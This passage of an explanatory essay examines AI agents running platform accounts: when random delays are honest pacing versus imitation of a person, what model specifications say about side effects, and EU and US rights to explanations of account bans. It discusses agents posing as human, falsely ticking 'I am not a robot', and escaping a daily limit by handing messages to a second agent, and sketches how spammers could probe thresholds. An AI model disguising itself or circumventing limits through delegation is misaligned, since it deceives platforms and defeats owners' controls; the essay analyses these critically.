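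Random delays count as pacing if they reduce the platform's peak load. Suppose an outage interrupts 1,000 of Potbot's agents, and the platform tells them all to wait a minute. If they return together, the platform gets 1,000 requests in the same second. If each waits a further random time of up to ten minutes, the platform gets fewer than two requests a second on average.

One way to tell cautious use from imitation is to ask whether the delay would still be useful if the platform knew that an agent was responsible. The delays after the outage would still be useful, but making the gaps look human would not. The same test works for an agent that runs only from nine to five. If the platform knew about it, the agent would still have a reason to keep those hours if they let the owner answer its questions, but not if they only made the account seem to belong to someone who sleeps at night.

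A platform can detect a delay but not the reason for it. Commslayer's agent kept to an hourly limit, which is pacing, but it also waited a random time before each reply, which could be pacing or imitation of a person. Even a low volume can be ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues list it among the techniques that have got bots past basic detection systems. Someone who scrapes through 100 accounts may look well paced on each one while hiding how much they take in total.

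If an agent signs its requests, the platform is unlikely to mistake it for the account's owner, however irregular its timing. It is harder to judge whether an agent is imitating a human when it uses an ordinary browser without identifying itself. Such an agent hasn't necessarily faked anything, and the platform may still detect it from its regular timing. But it makes a false statement if it ticks a box labelled "I am not a robot".

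The platform's rules determine whether an agent may use it at all. If they forbid automation, an agent breaks them even if it identifies itself and sends only one message a day. An agent that doesn't identify itself also breaks the rules if they allow only agents that do, even if it acts slowly and at regular intervals. A careful agent therefore needs both an honest purpose and a use that the platform permits.

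### What developers tell their agents

Principals seldom tell an agent how fast to work, so it usually has to choose a pace. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects models working as agents to fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Any protection this gives a user's account depends on the model counting damage to the account's standing as a side effect.

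The October 2025 version of the Model Spec told models to minimise "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harm from actions that the user might not have intended to allow. A ban after a month of successful requests fits that description. But the examples of side effects, such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files, didn't include damage to an account's standing. A model could check each of the 400 outreach messages against those examples, conclude that the owner had authorised it, and never consider how the messages together might affect her account.

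The same version required the model and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause for approval. It recommended a structured record of these limits, with fields such as permitted tools and maximum cost. Any agents the model delegated work to had to follow the same limits. Such a record could include the pottery shop's pacing rules, which limit the whole account to 10 messages a day to new contacts, require a stop at any identity check and forbid any increase without the owner's approval.

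OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version makes controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle and gives clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs.

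In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi explains that users couldn't override the principle when it was a root-level rule, but they can explicitly override a user-level rule. The pottery shop's owner could presumably now tell her agent to put speed ahead of avoiding side effects. She might not realise that those side effects could include harm to her account's standing. The practical change may be small, because users could already authorise a good deal.

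Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new version that comes close to the problem of mimicry. A user asks the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline's customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

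By the same reasoning, an instruction to keep an account open "whatever it takes" wouldn't permit an agent to pose as a human. The comparison is imperfect because imitating a person's typing isn't a spoken or written lie. The example also doesn't settle what the model should do if the owner explicitly asks for a disguise. The 2025 version prohibited deception unless applicable instructions explicitly authorised it.

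Two other parts of the new version support the pacing rules. Clubic reports that a model with permission to pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 must still stop if the supplier's bank details change. An unexpected identity check seems a similar reason to stop, even if the owner has approved the day's messages. According to thezvi, the new version also prohibits models from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agent that used up its daily allowance and passed the remaining messages to a second agent would seem to break this rule.

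None of this guidance shows how the models behave. OpenAI said that its models don't yet fully reflect the updated document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *Claude’s constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's ideals for its models, warns that Claude may not always live up to them. Anthropic promises to be open about such gaps, for example in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models. An owner who relies on a daily limit should therefore have ordinary software enforce it where she can, so that messages over the limit don't go out even if the agent tries to send them.

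## What account holders can find out about their standing

The pottery shop's owner could choose a safer pace for her agent if she knew her account's standing with the platform. European Union law gives her several ways to find out, but most apply only after a penalty, so they are more useful for an appeal than for deciding what her agent should do next.

Suppose she trades from Ireland. The following EU rights could then apply to her:

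| Law | Who can use it | When the information comes | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 17 | Users of services that host content | When the restriction begins | The facts and the rule behind the penalty |
| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 4 | Businesses that reach consumers through a platform | By the start of a suspension, and usually 30 days before a termination | Reasons that refer to specific facts |
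| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | Individuals | Usually within a month of a request | A copy of their data and, for some automated decisions, an explanation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Individuals seriously affected by a fully automated decision | After the decision | Review by a person and a chance to contest the decision |

### Reasons for a penalty

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires companies that host users' content to explain their restrictions. The text of Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers suspended and terminated accounts and content that a platform has made harder to find. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the explanation includes the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and the facts and circumstances. A notice that gives rule-breaking automation as the only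 explanation would probably be too vague. Mondaq's *Legal steps for suspending user accounts on online platforms* notes that the user should get the explanation when the restriction begins, so it isn't an advance warning.

The Amsterdam District Court applied Article 17 to a hidden restriction in *Mekić v. X* (2024). X had made Danny Mekić's account harder to find after he posted about an EU proposal on child abuse material. The court found that X had not given him proper reasons. In a separate judgment under the GDPR, it treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him, and ordered X to explain it. The court rejected X's general appeal to trade secrets.

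Article 17 may not cover the pottery shop's ban. It applies when a platform objects to information that the user provided, such as a post or an ad. Meta could argue that it banned the shop because of how fast the agent worked, regardless of what the ads contained. The DSA also makes an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, and its preamble mentions bots as one way of spreading it. The shop's ads aren't deceptive, but a platform that has mistaken the shop for a spammer might believe it doesn't have to explain the ban.

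If the EU's Digital Services Act applies, the account holder has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge under Article 20. The platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Under Article 21, the account holder can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Small platforms are exempt from both articles.

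The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 normally requires a marketplace to give a seller its reasons 30 days before terminating her account. This is the only right in the table that reliably provides a warning, but it has large exceptions. The marketplace can skip the notice period if it shows that she repeatedly broke its terms, and it can suspend her without waiting 30 days. The regulation also excludes some online advertising tools, so it might protect her marketplace shop but not her advertising account.

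Sellers may soon lose this right, because the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, would repeal the regulation. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, objects that the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation's definitions and that legislators would have to renegotiate that act first. An automated legislative tracker, BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, still listed the proposal as under negotiation on 7 October 2026. The regulation applies until the proposal becomes law, and the final text could keep some of the regulation's duties for a transitional period.

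### Asking for the score

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, an individual can ask a company for a copy of her personal data at any time, whether or not it has penalized her. This right extends to a profile the company has generated about her. A risk score for a sole trader's account is probably personal data too. If the pottery shop were a limited company, the shop itself would have no such right.

The answer to a request for a risk score may come too late to help. A company normally has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. The invented account was banned on day 29, so if its owner had requested her score on the day the agent took over, the platform could lawfully have replied after the ban. Even a faster reply would give the score for only one past day, and an agent can't request a new one before every action.

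The right to an explanation of how the score works is narrower. Dutch courts read it as applying only to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* because an algorithm can play a decisive part even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which granted a request for an explanation in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

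### The rulings on Uber and Ola

The Dutch reading comes from three April 2023 rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in cases brought by drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had dismissed some of the drivers for alleged fraud. It said its staff reviewed such cases, which would have put the decisions outside Article 22. According to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from the group that supported the drivers, the court found that this review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The reviewers worked in Krakow and never heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not made their qualifications clear.

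Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for its drivers, similar to a platform's hidden risk score, and used it to help decide who got which work. A lower court ruled in 2021 that the score was a form of profiling because Ola used personal data to predict drivers' behaviour, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. The appeal court ordered Ola to disclose meaningful information about how it used the score.

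According to Metikoš, the court required Uber and Ola to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court replied that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information.

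The TechCrunch article *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) describes an October 2023 ruling in which a judge in Amsterdam considered the partial information Uber had given three drivers. Uber had told two of them nothing about the automated flags that led to the review of their accounts. By the time of the ruling, it owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

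Uber had told the third driver much more. An automated rule had compared the number of rides he completed with the number of cancelled rides for which he received a fee. He had collected a disproportionate number of cancellation fees in a short time. He wanted to know what ratio Uber treated as fraud, but the judge let Uber keep it secret. Uber had argued that publishing the ratio would make it "childishly easy" to commit fraud just below it.

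By the same reasoning, Meta might have to tell the pottery shop's owner that it had compared copied ads with new ones, but not how many copies it allowed. She would then know that her agent should copy fewer ads, but would have to guess how many it could copy.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the claim of secrecy

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a similar dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, had given her information that suggested her credit was very good, but refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets.

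The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be short and easy to understand, so a complicated formula isn't enough. The company also can't avoid explaining a decision because its calculations are complex. That matters for a model like Facebook's, because its own designers find its decisions hard to interpret.

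The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. When damage to an account has built up slowly, this could be more useful than a list of actions. In the invented example, no single action caused the ban, but the platform could truthfully tell the owner that it would not have happened at 15 changes a day instead of 20. She could then give her next agent a limit of 15 changes a day.

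That answer would also reveal the kind of number that Uber was allowed to hide. Under the 2025 judgment, a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the account holder's interests against the platform's. A judge who saw the threshold might still decide to keep it from the account holder. But under the same judgment, EU law doesn't allow a rule like the one Austria had, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

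A person's involvement may also matter less than Uber hoped. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The ruling doesn't directly cover a moderator who approves whatever the model recommends, because the moderator works for the platform rather than another company. But it weakens the argument that a person at the end of the process always removes the right to an explanation.

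These cases took years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and the Court of Justice was still explaining what she should receive more than five years later. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automated decisions to deactivate drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a complaint made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber plans to appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says its temporary suspensions were usually brief.

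The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus could also weaken these rights. It would let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. A company might use that to refuse a request from someone who wants her account back. The proposal would also make fully automated decisions under a contract easier to justify. A June 2026 draft from two European Parliament committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

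### The contrast with US credit law

US law gives people who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application or closes a credit account generally has 30 days to give its main reasons or tell the customer that she can ask for them. The lender has to name what counted against her, such as missed payments or too many recent applications, and can't just say that her score was too low.

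The customer can also get free copies of her credit reports and correct mistakes before she applies. If a lender refuses her because of a score based on one of these reports, it also has to tell her the score, but it doesn't have to reveal its cutoff or explain exactly how each factor affected the result. Credit applicants therefore get roughly the same information as the third Uber driver got, without having to sue.

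These rules don't cover an advertising ban, because the platform isn't refusing credit. They do show that a business can give reasons for a score-based decision without making the score useless. But giving reasons may be riskier for a platform than for a lender. A loan applicant has a verified identity and usually one long credit history, so he would damage his own record by experimenting with the lender's rules. On many platforms, a spammer can experiment with newly opened accounts.

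### Signals an agent could read in advance

An account holder's agent needs information about the account's standing before the platform imposes a penalty, and in a form that software can read. Account-status pages, rate-limit headers and warnings with a grace period could each provide some of it.

Discord's and Amazon's status pages already let an agent check for recorded violations before it starts work. An API would be more reliable, since an agent can misread a page after a redesign. Format also mattered in the Ola case, where the court considered another GDPR right, which lets people move data they have given one service to another. The court ruled that PDF files did not count as a machine-readable format, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

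A live risk score would help an abuser much more than a list of past violations, since he usually knows already which of his posts the platform removed. He could copy one ad, check the score, change the time of day and check again until he had worked out what the platform measures.

Rate-limit headers, such as GitHub's count of remaining requests, are easy to provide and reveal little that users couldn't learn by exceeding the limit. But they only cover the next hour, not the account's overall standing. A platform could add a field for standing with three values, such as "normal", "caution" and "at risk". An agent that read "caution" could stop and ask its owner, even without knowing the account's risk score.

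Even a status field with only three values would help a spammer find a threshold. Suppose a platform warns accounts that exceed some number of actions a day, and the spammer knows only that the number is between 1 and 1,000. The spammer can find it in 10 tests by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. On one account, this takes 10 days if the platform updates the field daily, or 10 weeks if it updates the field weekly.

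Weekly updates won't slow the spammer much if he has many accounts. He could run 31 accounts at evenly spaced levels in the first week and narrow the range to at most 32 numbers, then use another 31 accounts to find the exact number in the second week. The platform could make this harder by showing the field only to accounts with, say, six months of ordinary activity, as Amazon does with its protection against sudden deactivation. An owner with one old account would get the warning, but the spammer would have to maintain 62 accounts for half a year or buy old ones.

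A warning with a grace period would do the most for the owner of the invented account. If the platform warned her on the evening of day 22 and promised to cancel the ban once her score fell below 300, she could save the account in a day. Returning to 5 changes on day 23 would lower her score from 302.9 to 292.8. The platform already waits seven days after a score crosses 300 before it bans the account, so the grace period would add no delay.

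An earlier warning would give the owner more time to act. If the platform warned accounts at a score of 240, she would hear on day 13, nine days before the score crossed the threshold. She could miss the message for a week and still have two days to respond. The platform should send the warning to her as well as to the agent, in case the agent ignores or doesn't recognise it.

A spammer could act as fast as possible until he received a warning and then slow down. He would gain little on that account, because staying below the threshold in the long run would limit him to an average of about 15 actions a day, which the platform already tolerates. But he could also start his next hundred accounts at 15 actions a day, which is a larger problem. The services in the Instagram experiment made the same kind of adjustment once they could see the blocks. A warning that gave no number would make this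 harder.

The platform could also limit each account to one grace period a year and offer none for serious violations such as fraud or threats. An honest owner would rarely need a second one if she told her agent to slow down after the first. A spammer could get more only by using more accounts, each of which would first need the required six months of ordinary activity.
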